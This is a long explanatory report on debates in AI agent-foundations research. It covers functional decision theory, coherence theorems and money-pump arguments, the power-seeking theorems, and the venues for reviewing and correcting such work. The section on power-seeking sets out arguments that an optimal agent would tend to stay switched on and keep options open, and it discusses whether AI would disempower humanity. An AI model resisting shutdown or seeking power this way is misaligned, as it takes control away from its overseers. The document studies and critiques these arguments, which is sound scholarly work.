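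FDT recommends the left box because an agent with that policy almost never finds a bomb, whereas an agent who takes the right box almost always pays $100. With an error rate of 1 in 10^24, this recommendation holds for anyone who values avoiding that death at less than $10^26. MacAskill objected that the agent can see the bomb and knows exactly what each choice will bring. He argued that in such cases any acceptable theory must recommend the option with the better outcome.

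Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft, compared this to a gambler who loses a bet at trillion-trillion-to-one odds and then calls the bet irrational. Agents who take the left box do better under the probabilities MacAskill specified. Other commenters noted that someone who could make a binding commitment before seeing the boxes would commit to the left one, even if they were selfish. One of them replied in MacAskill's defense that no such commitment had been made.

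Both sides agree on what FDT recommends and how often each policy leads to death. They disagree about whether to judge a choice by the probabilities before the agent looks in the box, as Demski's standard assumes, or after, as MacAskill's principle assumes. Neither can refute the other because each assumes its own answer to that question.

One commenter found that MacAskill's bomb example was incomplete because it did not specify what the simulated agent saw. If the simulated agent saw an empty left box, an agent can take the left box when it is empty and the right box when the left one contains a bomb. UDT recommends this policy, and presumably FDT does too, so nobody burns. The example works against FDT only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb, in which case the real agent can't tell whether it is the simulation.

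MacAskill made one clear mistake. Demski had commented on the draft that FDT aims to do best by the agent's original probabilities. MacAskill replied that this would require someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but then found that they preferred hummus, to choose avocado anyway. But FDT evaluates policies for responding to information. If the original chance of preferring avocado was 70%, always choosing avocado gives the person their favourite 70% of the time, while choosing whichever they turn out to prefer gives it to them every time, so the second policy is better even by the original probabilities.

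### Which systems run the same algorithm

MacAskill's other objections concern when a prediction depends on the agent's decision procedure. Suppose Scots tend to take one box, the English tend to take two, and the predictor knows only where you come from. She isn't running anything like your algorithm, so FDT would apparently tell you to take both boxes. MacAskill thought this removed much of the reason for adopting FDT, since most real predictions work this way. Demski was willing to accept that FDT might recommend two boxes when the prediction method is so crude. He also thought one Scot's reasoning might have something in common with another's, in which case the prediction would depend weakly on your decision procedure.

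MacAskill also imagined gradually changing a mere statistical cause into a predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change would make FDT switch from taking two boxes to taking one. Demski correctly answered that every theory that maximises expected utility has such switching points, but at an ordinary one the two options are almost equally good. If running the same algorithm is all or nothing, the value of taking one box could instead jump by nearly $1,000,000. FDT can avoid the jump only if dependence comes in degrees. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect prediction weakens the dependence, but they don't explain how to measure it.

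It may also be unclear whether two systems run the same algorithm. MacAskill described a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and vice versa. The two calculators compute the same thing if the sign has the opposite meaning abroad, but different things if it has its usual meaning. He concluded that the answer depends on how people interpret the machines, and FDT's advice would depend on that interpretation too.

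Demski called this "obviously a big challenge", though he believed any theory of which physical systems have minds would also have to answer it. He thought the paper was vague because "FDT" was partly an umbrella term, and that it had "dropped the ball" by not giving a simple setting in which fairness is exactly defined. He proposed using one-player games with all the probabilities specified. UDT always chooses the policy with the highest expected utility in these games, calculated before any observation, because that is its rule for choosing. This makes the claim of superiority precise, but it won't persuade someone who rejects that standard.

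MacAskill and Schwarz each thought CDT could explain FDT's appeal. MacAskill suggested applying CDT to character as well as to acts, so that it can be right to become someone who cooperates even if each act of cooperation is a mistake. Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about others or is too proud to give in to blackmail. The October 2022 commenter objected that changing an agent's goals to get better choices leaves no way to judge its decision theory separately.

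### "Cheating Death in Damascus"

A related paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, did pass peer review. Soares and Levinstein (2017) presented FDT in it at a workshop on formal epistemology, and *The Journal of Philosophy* published a version in 2020. Benjamin Levinstein was an academic philosopher, with posts at Rutgers and the University of Illinois at the time of the workshop.

The title refers to a story in which a man learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. Death has already predicted whether he will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and will be waiting in the predicted city. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, fleeing costs $1,000 and survival is worth $1,000,000. A CDT agent that expects to choose one option prefers the other. An FDT agent accepts that Death will be wherever it goes, so it stays and saves the $1,000.

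The agent can then buy a truly random coin for $1. Death can't predict the coin, so using it gives the agent a 50% chance of survival. The CDT agent declines because it treats Death's location as independent of its choice, and so acts as if it already had at least a 50% chance of surviving.

The workshop abstract argues that CDT and EDT both face "fatal counterexamples", some of them new, and that FDT solves both sets. This claim is narrower than saying that FDT wins every fair problem, and readers can check it case by case, but it still depends on whether the cases really are counterexamples. Schwarz denied that CDT, properly spelled out, goes wrong in any case he knew of, and MacAskill had read a revised version of the paper before writing his critique. Publication did not settle whether FDT is right, but it does support Schwarz's view that the longer paper failed mainly because of how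 it presented and defended the theory.

### The debate since 2020

Schwarz had argued that evolution need not favour FDT, because it could produce the same behaviour by making people care about one another. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020, revised 2021), a paper in theoretical economics, examined how FDT agents behave and what this implies for humans.

He had also written that problems like Newcomb's practically never arise in the real world. In November 2022, a commenter on his blog challenged this with the example of an aircraft that has three identical autopilots and follows the majority. Each autopilot knows that the other two will almost certainly agree and outvote it. In the commenter's set-up, its own command matters only if both of the others have failed, and in that case the plane should land at the nearest airport. A CDT autopilot might therefore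 choose to divert on every routine flight, and so would its two copies.

Schwarz first answered that the details matter and that the system was badly designed. He then considered three human pilots who vote using the same data. CDT seemed to tell them to divert, although intuitively they should carry on. He called this "at first glance, perplexing" and said it looked like a version of Newcomb's problem that would be relatively easy to set up.

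The commenter did not think FDT would do better. When an FDT autopilot considers a command, it may have to suppose that all three autopilots also gave that command in similar situations earlier in the flight. That supposition would contradict its instrument readings, and the commenter expected it to crash. Schwarz at first doubted that it would, but then saw why FDT might do even worse than CDT and wished for a simple example to confirm this. EDT handles the case without trouble.

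Forum users were still arguing about FDT in 2026. Posts linking to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* include defences of FDT from 2021, 2022 and 2025, and three posts published between 29 June and 8 July 2026. One of these, "Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong", had a score of −13 on LessWrong and 7 on the EA Forum. Another, which proposed recasting the approach as "commitment theory", had a score of 61 on LessWrong.

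## 2007 to 2026: theorems cited for more than they prove

Yudkowsky and Soares's mistaken claim about Joyce's representation theorem was a small part of one paper, but a similar claim about older theorems circulated in AI safety for more than fifteen years. The claim is that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent risks choosing a dominated strategy unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy does at least as well in every situation and better in at least one.

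An agent is representable in this way if its choices fit some assignment of utilities and probabilities, even if it never does the calculation. If the claim were true, researchers could predict something about very capable AI systems without knowing how they were built, since such systems would presumably not throw away things they value.

### Where the claim came from

The claim goes back to Steve Omohundro, whose company, Self-Aware Systems, was working on self-improving software. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he explained that the classical theorems of economics start from axioms that a rational agent is supposed to accept. He thought it would be hard to argue that an AI with a complicated history must obey any particular axioms, and more convincing to show that breaking them leaves an agent worse off. He therefore rebuilt the argument around "vulnerabilities", which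 use up an agent's resources without any benefit by the agent's own standards.

Omohundro's main example of a vulnerability is an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, so it drives in circles, wasting time and energy. Other vulnerabilities involve roulette wheels and horse races, where a bookmaker can offer a set of bets that the agent will accept but that guarantee it a loss. Omohundro then stated a theorem that an agent with none of these vulnerabilities "must behave as a rational economic agent".

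About six weeks later, in a talk at Stanford published as *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), he credited the resource-loss claim to von Neumann, Anscombe and Aumann. He said the "basic content" of their theorem was that an agent who does not maximise expected utility is "vulnerable to resource loss with no benefit". Their theorems do not mention resource loss, and he had earlier described that part as his own.

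The argument also doesn't cover an agent that cannot compare two options, because none of the vulnerabilities in the September talk applies to it. Someone who prefers a free apple to the same apple for a cent, but has no preference between an orange and either apple offer, has no circular preferences. But they also lack a complete ranking, which an agent needs for a single utility function to represent its preferences. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, later identified this as the first error in Omohundro's paper on the subject.

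Even the driving example is incomplete, because an agent that knows it can make only three drives, one along each leg of the circle, can avoid going all the way around. It can foresee that from Berkeley it would drive on to Palo Alto, so it stops in San Francisco, having made one drive that it wanted to make. Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments* fixes this by changing the order of the offers. In the three-city example, the agent is first offered the chance to pay a small toll to stay in Palo Alto for good. If it refuses, it can go to Berkeley, and if it refuses that too, it can choose between San Francisco and staying in Palo Alto for free. It would choose San Francisco over Palo Alto at the last step, so it would choose Berkeley over San Francisco at the second. It therefore pays the toll at the first step to avoid ending up in Berkeley, although it could have stayed in Palo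 Alto for free.

### Years of argument about the consequences

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) traces the argument from Omohundro to Yudkowsky, who developed it in 2015, and then through posts by other writers. Yudkowsky's best-known version is *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), written for Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of mathematics and AI alignment. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* describes the family of such theorems as "rather large and very technical", so a reader who doubted the claim had no single theorem to look up.

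Critics mostly argued about what followed from the theorems. Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that any behaviour can count as maximising expected utility. A robot that twitches at random for an hour perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 to that exact sequence of twitches and 0 to every other. So the theorems could not show that an AI would pursue recognisable goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued against Shah that the theorems still gave a reason to expect pressure towards such goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* repeats Shah's point and adds that the arguments apply only to creatures with preferences that their own choices could thwart.

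In February 2023, Thornley made a more basic objection in a LessWrong post, *There are no coherence theorems*. He compared the claim with each theorem that people had cited for it.

### What the cited theorems assume and conclude

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about preferences between gambles with known probabilities. It has four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
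- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of C is small enough, and keep B when that chance is large enough.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that might give A to the same gamble with B in A's place.

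Any agent that satisfies all four axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility. The theorem does not prove that an agent that breaks an axiom will lose anything.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives both a utility function and probabilities, rather than assuming the probabilities are known. It starts from preferences between acts whose results depend on unknown facts. Its axioms again include completeness and transitivity, and its conclusion also doesn't involve dominated strategies.

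Dutch book theorems do involve a guaranteed loss. Suppose an agent will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells it both collects $1.20 and pays out $1 either way. In general, an agent whose betting prices break the rules of probability is open to a sure loss. This result assumes that the agent has a price at which it will take either side of any bet, and it concerns the agent's probabilities, not how the agent ranks everything else it might get.

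The complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, comes closest to the claim. Suppose there are two possible situations and three policies. P scores 10 in the first situation and 0 in the second, Q scores 0 and 10, and R scores 4 in both. Neither P nor Q dominates R, but choosing between them with a fair coin toss does, because it averages 5 in each situation. R also fails to maximise expected utility whatever probabilities the agent gives the two situations. One of them must have a probability of at least 50%, so either P or Q averages at least 5. In general, a policy avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the situations.

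This theorem connects domination with expected utility, as the claim requires. But the scores of 10, 4 and 0 are utilities, and assigning them requires comparing every outcome with every other. The theorem therefore assumes completeness and transitivity, and does not apply to an agent that lacks either.

Some defenders of the claim complain that critics usually know only the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and attack its axioms, when other theorems matter more. That is a fair complaint against many critics, but Thornley covered the other theorems too. His title depends on a narrow definition of "coherence theorem". The Dutch book and complete class theorems would qualify if the term meant any theorem that connects consistency with avoiding losses, but they don't under his definition, which matches how Omohundro and others had stated the claim.

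### The pump against incomplete preferences

Thornley accepted that, besides theorems that assume completeness, there are money-pump arguments for it. These arguments try to show that an agent without a given property will pay for something it could have kept for free.

Suppose an agent prefers an apple to the same apple minus one cent, but has no preference between an orange and either of them. *Money-Pump Arguments* uses this insensitivity to the lost cent to distinguish a gap in someone's preferences from a tie. If the agent were exactly indifferent between the apple and the orange, it would prefer the orange to the apple minus one cent. The distinction is needed because an agent that called all its ties "gaps" and otherwise behaved as before would be no easier to exploit.

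The agent starts with A. A trader offers B in exchange, and the agent may accept because it has no objection. The trader then offers A− for B, and again the agent may accept. If it makes both trades, it ends up with A−, though it could have kept A.

But the agent doesn't have to make the second trade. Under a policy Thornley proposed, it never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down, so an agent that gave up A for B will refuse A−. It can still choose either of two options it doesn't rank, unless its past choices rule one out. Petersen (2023) later stated a choice rule of this type formally, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites it as protecting agents with incomplete preferences against money pumps.

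The policy can make the agent take the worse of two options and leave the better one unless the agent's strict preferences are transitive. Suppose they are transitive, and the policy rules out Y because the agent earlier turned down Z, which it prefers to Y. If the agent also prefers Y to X, then it prefers Z to X, so the policy rules out X too. This argument fails when preferences are circular. In the three-city example, an agent that has refused the toll and then Berkeley must also refuse San Francisco, because it prefers Berkeley to San Francisco. It has to stay in Palo Alto, although it prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto.

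The agent also needs foresight. Suppose it swaps A for B without knowing that the trader will then withdraw the orange and leave it a choice between A− and an even more expensive apple. Both are worse than A, which it has turned down, so the policy forbids both. An agent that knows what choices are coming can avoid this by listing the outcomes it could reach, picking one to which it prefers no other, and acting to reach it. Such an outcome always exists if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and the list is finite. Anything the agent turns down along the way was also on the list, so nothing it has turned down is better than its target, and the policy never blocks the target.

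### Gustafsson's forced version

Gustafsson agrees that the simple pump is a poor way to make money, because the agent might stop at B, and then the trader has only swapped one fruit for another. Gustafsson therefore designed a longer pump, in which B− is the orange minus a cent and A−− is the apple minus two cents. The agent knows the whole sequence in advance.

| Choice | If the agent accepts | If it declines |
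|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | It goes on to choice 2 |
| 2 | A−− | It goes on to choice 3 |
| 3 | B | It goes on to choice 4 |
| 4 | B− | It keeps A |

The agent reasons backwards. At choice 4 it has no preference between A and B−, so it might take either. Declining at choice 3 could leave it with B−, which is worse than B, and could not get it anything better than B, so a cautious agent accepts B. At choice 2 it has no preference between A−− and B, so it might accept or decline. Declining at choice 1 could therefore leave it with A−−, which is worse than A−, and could not get it anything better than A−. So it accepts A−, and has paid a cent for an apple it already had.

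This argument needs several assumptions, and the most important here is Decision-Tree Separability, Gustafsson's name for the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point, not on what it passed up earlier. Thornley's policy violates this principle. If an agent following the policy has declined B at choice 3, it will not take B− at choice 4, so it will keep A. Knowing this, it can safely decline every offer.

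*Money-Pump Arguments* recognises that a view like Thornley's would block the argument. It treats the apple the agent passed up as a sunk cost, which should not affect later decisions. A later section also argues against escaping money pumps by sticking to a plan. The philosophical disagreement is over whether an agent may let its past choices restrict its present ones.

Whether Thornley's policy is rational matters less for predicting what an AI will do, since a designer could build the policy into a system even if philosophers call it irrational. Gustafsson himself says that his argument against circular preferences is not meant to show that they are likely to have bad effects. The argument rests on the principle that rationality shouldn't depend on luck, so it needs only one possible situation, however unlikely, in which the agent pays and gets nothing in return.

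### Two replies to Thornley

One reply is that a money pump argument can easily supply the missing assumption. If the argument shows that agents with incomplete preferences risk pursuing a dominated strategy, then it and the complete class theorem together support the original claim. This is reasonable, but the conclusion then depends on the money pump argument being sound. Gustafsson's arguments for other axioms depend on it too, because he uses completeness as a premise in his argument for transitivity, and transitivity as a premise in his argument for independence. A reader who rejects the money pump argument for completeness therefore loses the support for all three axioms and keeps only the separate argument against circular preferences.

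Another reply is that following Thornley's policy is much like completing the agent's preferences. Once the agent has given up A for B, it refuses A− as if it preferred B to A−. Each choice rules out more options, so over many trades the agent behaves more and more like one with complete preferences.

That is true within a single run, but the ranking depends on the history. Let B+ be the orange plus a cent, and suppose the agent has no preference between B+ and A−. After turning down A, it will take B and refuse A−. After turning down B+, it will take A− and refuse B. No fixed ranking of fruit and cents gives both results. Somebody could keep the representation by including the history in each outcome, so that "an orange after refusing an apple" has its own utility. But Shah's objection would then apply again, since any behaviour would maximise something. Gustafsson would also reject this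 change, because in his theory two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to care about the difference.

### Wentworth and Lorell's toy theorem

John Wentworth wrote in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024) that there was a lot of confusion about what coherence theorems do and don't show. That August, he and David Lorell published *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, which proves a small one. In its model, the current state and the agent's action determine the next state, and only the final state has value.

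If every final state has the same value, every policy is optimal, so that case is trivial. The theorem identifies the policies that are optimal only in that case, which are those whose choices, followed from one to the next, connect all the final states in a circle. For example, suppose an agent can reach either of two final states, X and Y, from each of two starting points, and it goes to X from one and to Y from the other. The first choice is optimal only if X is worth at least as much as Y, and the second only if Y is worth at least as much as X. Both can be optimal only if X and Y have the same value, which would give the agent no reason to pursue one over the other.

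This theorem is correct and links a pattern of choices to the absence of any goal about final states. But it doesn't answer Thornley, because it gives every final state a numerical value and so assumes completeness. The agent with the fruit shows why this matters. From one starting point, it takes A when it could have A−. From another, it takes B when it could have A. From a third, it takes A− when it could have B. These choices form a circle, so the theorem implies that the agent is indifferent among all three. Yet the agent never takes A− when A is available, and whichever of these points it starts from, it doesn't end up with something worse than it could have had.

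One commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* thought the theorem looked right but objected to how people use such results. The commenter said that people defend the modest claim that an agent can be represented as a utility maximiser, then rely on the much stronger claim that it will work like one internally or have the sort of goals that make it dangerous.

### Where the dispute stands

Philosophers have moved away from the original claim in published work, but they disagree about what is wrong with it. In a paper accepted by *Philosophical Studies*, Bales argues that the case for expecting AI to maximise expected utility fails at continuity rather than completeness. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, a penny to avoid a 0.01% risk, and so on for ever smaller risks. That may be odd, but each penny buys a lower risk, so the agent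 has not suffered a guaranteed loss. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model an AI's behaviour.

Bales also doubts that advanced AI would avoid every possible money pump. Companies face strong competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards keep voting because hardly anybody exploits this, or because voting has other advantages. An AI would likewise gain nothing from protection against trades that nobody offers, and a consistent ranking would not protect it from fraud or threats. Exact maximisation may also take more computation than any system could perform. Bales concludes only that the risk of exploitation would push AI some way towards maximising expected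 utility, mainly in the situations it is likely to meet.

*Absolutist AI* (2023), which considers AI systems with constraints that no benefit can outweigh, cites Thornley as evidence that the argument is contested. It describes Gustafsson as showing only that agents with incomplete preferences *may* pursue dominated strategies. That description fits the simple pump, but the longer one is meant to show that they *must*. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* concludes that coherence arguments are weaker than the AI alignment literature has often assumed.

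Technical papers now tend to mention the axioms. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that the theorems depend on axioms and warns that preferences can be incomplete. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still calls von Neumann and Morgenstern's result "the classical coherence theorem", but correctly describes such theorems as deriving utility maximisation from axioms about preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects to the completeness axiom for a practical reason. When companies collect human judgments to train AI systems, they generally make people choose between two answers without letting them call the two incomparable, which can make perfectly rational people look irrational.

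None of these works contains a theorem showing, without assuming completeness, that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must maximise expected utility. Thornley was therefore right about the literal claim. The remaining argument has disputed premises, but people who find Decision-Tree Separability obvious can still accept it.

His post has an appendix of papers and posts that make the mistake, but corrections are hard to find in them. Omohundro's page for his 2007 paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, offers a version revised on 21 January 2008 but no correction. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* opens with a note that Yudkowsky wrote it for Arbital in 2017, but the note does not mention the dispute. Grace's post opens with a caveat that she had not read everything on the topic, and no later notice appears there. LessWrong's page on the subject,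 *Coherence Arguments*, was still a stub in May 2026, with Yudkowsky's essay and Thornley's post listed below it, each with a score of 158.

### Power-seeking and optimal policies

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and two others, states the conditions of its theorems clearly. The overclaims came from readers who left those conditions out.

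A small example illustrates the main idea. An agent can go through a left-hand door into a single room, where it must stay, or through a right-hand door into a hall with three rooms, where it can pick one. Each of the four rooms has a different reward. Whatever the rewards are, three-quarters of the ways to arrange them among the rooms put the best one behind the right-hand door, which makes going right the optimal policy.

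The theorems extend this to more complicated worlds. Roughly, suppose the options that one action leaves open include a copy of those that another leaves open. Then, for any reward function, at least half of its rearrangements make the first action optimal. Being switched off resembles the single room because it leaves only one future, so for most rearrangements, an agent that cares enough about the long run does best by staying on. "Power" in the paper means roughly the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

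People cited "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" as a proof that advanced AI systems would tend to seek power. The paper proves that, in environments with certain symmetries, optimal policies tend to seek power under most permutations of a reward function. Developers do not choose rewards by permuting them at random. If they put the highest reward in a room on the left, an optimal agent goes left, regardless of what it would do under other permutations. Training also seldom finds an optimal policy, and a trained system need not be trying to get reward.

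Turner and Prasad Tadepalli partly removed this limitation in 2022. They showed that many ways of making decisions have the same tendency, even if they are far from optimal, as long as changing a parameter, such as the goal, can redirect them towards different outcomes. They did not establish which parameters training would produce. Turner has since written that he sometimes fantasises about retracting the 2021 paper so that it stops misleading people into thinking optimal policies are a practical guide to what reinforcement learning produces.

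Philosophers have examined the wider argument too. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Dmitri Gallow asked what rational agents would do if their desires were picked at random. He found that they would lean towards choices that keep more options open, leave less to chance and preserve their present desires, but he found no bias towards acquiring resources or self-improvement. He thought the biases he did find gave at best weak support to the prediction that superintelligent AI would lead to catastrophe. In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*, David Thorstad argued that the leading theorems do not establish that artificial agents are likely to seek power in a way that would disempower humanity.

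## 2018 to 2026: unpublished research and attempts to organise review

Thornley could check the coherence claim against the theorems cited for it because both were public. After 2018, outsiders could not do this for much of MIRI's research.

### MIRI keeps its results private

In 2018, MIRI decided to keep most new results internal unless it explicitly chose to release them. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) gives several reasons. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time away from research. An insight about alignment might also help somebody build more capable AI, and it was hard to predict which insights would. Researchers said they had been avoiding ideas whose consequences they had not thought through, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group.

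MIRI expected the policy to reduce the feedback it got from visitors, remote scholars and researchers elsewhere. It planned to offset some of the damage to recruitment but thought it would probably bear the full loss of feedback.

The update plays down the value of outside readers, on the grounds that people who had read MIRI's papers often badly misunderstood the motivation for them. That may be true, but a reader can find a faulty step without sharing the motivation. The reviewer who found the gaps in Lemma 7 in 2016 doubted that the theorem did what MIRI wanted. Tickli spotted the misstated theorem in the 2013 draft on truth just by reading the statement closely.

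Anyone could read the results MIRI had posted before the policy, but only MIRI's own people could check the ones it later kept private, so nobody outside MIRI can say how many errors those contained or whether anyone caught them. The policy did not cover everything, and Demski and Garrabrant continued to publish on agent foundations, including Garrabrant's 2021 work on "finite factored sets", a mathematical framework that Demski later used.

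### The agent foundations team leaves

MIRI focused mainly on agent foundations from 2013, but moved its main effort to more engineering-heavy alignment research between 2017 and 2020. According to MIRI (2024), it began scaling back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and turned towards public awareness and governance in 2023. The agent foundations team, including Garrabrant and Demski, left at the end of June 2024 to work independently.

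The change made it easier to publish, since the team's new work no longer came under MIRI's policy, but its members had lost their salaries and shared employer, which made it harder to find time for research. In August, abramdemski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that discussions about the team's future had used up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He added that applying for grants and looking for jobs had taken more, and that he had not yet found funding.

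Few other people were able to check the work. *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) describes plans for a five-day conference on the mathematics of agency for about 35 people.

### Reviews on the forums

LessWrong has held an annual review since late 2019. Users nominate posts that are at least a year old, write reviews of them and vote. The delay gives readers time to notice flaws, but users vote on how valuable they find a post and don't have to check its proofs first.

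In 2021, Adam Shimi and two colleagues tried something closer to refereeing by writing long joint reviews of Alignment Forum posts. The posts included one on how much computing power advanced AI might need and a research agenda by Demski, neither of which had a theorem to check.

The organisers of the new Alignment Journal argue that feedback on forums is "extremely uneven" and that only the most popular work reliably gets a deep expert reading. The older research forum is a partial exception, since Eisenstat and Fallenstein found counterexamples there to conjectures that had a tiny audience. But they were already working on the same questions, and a stranger's proof could wait a long time for a reader, as gRR's 11-line proof did in 2012.

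### The ILIAD proceedings

ILIAD, a conference on the mathematics of AI alignment, first met in Berkeley from 28 August to 3 September 2024, with about 120 attendees. Its organisers wanted to combine the speed of a forum with the careful reading that a good journal requires. They published nine workshop papers from the meeting.

*Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) reports that the first attempt took more than eight months, when the organisers thought two should be the maximum. Everyone who submitted a paper had to review two others, which the organisers assigned at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. This is a poor way to find proof errors, because a careful outsider can notice that a step does not follow but is less likely to know that a lemma needs an extra assumption or that somebody proved the theorem years ago. The organisers judged the overall quality to be good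 but did not report any particular error that a reviewer had caught.

They changed the system for the second conference, ODYSSEY, in August 2025. They planned to post submissions publicly during review, and anyone could send the editor an unsolicited report. A useful review earned $200 and an excellent one $400. For each accepted paper, one reviewer could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract", a short public guide to the paper's contents, strengths and weaknesses. Each paper averaged two and a half reviews and cost about $850.

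Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer the authors' replies. Those later exchanges matter because reviewers can use them to check whether a repair works. For example, the revision of the 2016 paper on unbounded delays did not fix one of the faults the reviewer had identified.

### What the published reviews contain

The Alignment Journal has reprinted three of the ODYSSEY reviewer abstracts. One, by Daniel Herrmann, is about Demski's paper *Communication & Trust*, which tries to define a "fair" decision problem. Demski had criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's paper in 2019 for leaving that term undefined.

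Demski's definition divides the world into the agent's interior, its boundary and its environment. It also requires the agent to be able to communicate with itself in certain ways. An agent that can send advice to its other instances has less reason to rewrite them.

Demski proves two main theorems. The first is that, in certain fair problems, a UDT agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it trusts that it will follow its own advice. The second gives conditions under which this trust is self-fulfilling.

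Herrmann warns about what the theorems show, but does not report a mistake in either proof. He says the theorems rest on strong assumptions that need careful scrutiny, including that instances of an agent can recognise each other and coordinate. The framework also makes no distinction between two copies that see different things and one agent that might see either. This suits UDT and FDT better than their rivals, and Herrmann concludes that it limits the framework's use for deciding between the two camps. A reader who sees this warning next to the paper is less likely to cite the theorems as proof that UDT is the better theory.

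The other two reviews also point out limits. An anonymous reviewer describes a theorem about random neural networks as a fairly straightforward extension of known results. Rif Saurous notes that a paper's model of how AI systems gain general abilities includes no learning.

None of the three reviews reports a proof error, but the reviewers may still have found some. A reviewer abstract describes the accepted version of the paper, and the discussion that led to it stays confidential, so if a reviewer found a gap and the author filled it, the public would see only the finished proof. The 2016 reviews are more informative because Open Philanthropy published the reports themselves, including the objections to particular lines.

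### The Alignment Journal

The journal grew out of the ILIAD experiment. Its managing editors, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, want to publish papers about a month after submission, but do not expect to be that fast at first. By comparison, Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem took more than three years to go from preprint to journal publication. *An Alignment Journal* (MacKinlay and Riedel, 2026) says the journal will start with foundational research, including the theory of agents, because existing conferences serve it badly.

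The Alignment Journal accepts a paper only if its proofs are correct and it states each caveat as prominently as its seriousness warrants, in the abstract if necessary. The journal also invites counterexamples, refutations of published results, and accounts of formalisation attempts that failed for a clear reason. Much of the best corrective work in agent foundations was of this kind and appeared only as forum posts or comments.

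The journal will announce the papers it is reviewing so that researchers can volunteer to review them. An editor will decide who is qualified. Letting researchers volunteer keeps one advantage of the forums, where the people who found mistakes had chosen to read the work.

The organisers expect to pay between $500 and $2,000 for most reviews. Their suggested starting rate is $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with bonuses for speed and for writing the reviewer abstract. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. The page count excludes appendices, where many theoretical papers put their proofs. A reviewer would earn nothing extra for checking a 30-page proof there unless the organisers adjust the count, which they say they may do for papers with long appendices.

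They also plan to use AI to flag errors that software can check. Reviewers may use AI models too, but the journal will probably withhold its own AI report until they have submitted their reviews, to avoid influencing them.

When the journal announced its editors in 2026, it had only begun inviting papers from selected authors and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Its board of advisers includes Paul Christiano, whose 2013 draft was corrected by readers on LessWrong.

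### How each venue records a correction

A correction helps later readers only if they can find it. Agent foundations results have appeared in venues with very different habits:

| Venue | What happens to the old text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forum or blog post | The author can edit it in place, with or without a note | The revived conjecture about proof length has a note at the top saying that it failed. Schwarz's change to his blackmail example is visible only because a commenter had quoted the old wording |
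| Draft on an organisation's website | A new file can replace the old one at the same address | Comments are the best record of errors in the 2013 draft on truth |
| arXiv | Every version stays available, with its date | A footnote in the 2016 revision of the unbounded-delays paper calls an earlier definition "somewhat ill-defined" |
| Conference or journal | The published text stays as it is, and corrections appear separately | The correction to the 2016 "grain of truth" paper came in a new paper nine years later |

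Mistakes can be corrected fastest on forums, where a warning can be placed where readers will see it first. But this depends on the author, who may have lost interest or may not accept the criticism. arXiv keeps a better record, though readers often have to compare versions to find out why a paper changed. A journal's notice is more formal, but someone who has downloaded the original paper may never see it.

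None of these methods corrects the works that already cite a mistaken result. For each post, LessWrong lists the later posts that link to it, which helps readers look for objections, but writers who cited the result still have to notice the correction and change their own text. This is one reason the claim about coherence theorems survived in so many places after Thornley's post.

The ILIAD organisers considered a compromise for a future journal, under which authors could update a paper at any time while the reviewed version stayed available, and editors could order a new review if somebody found a problem. The Alignment Journal instead chose a fixed version of record. This gives other researchers a stable text to cite, but later corrections will have to appear elsewhere.

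### arXiv limits submissions

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) called this a stopgap while arXiv improved its moderation and worked out how authors should use AI tools. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support requests. Submissions rose again to about 42,000 in October despite the limit, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

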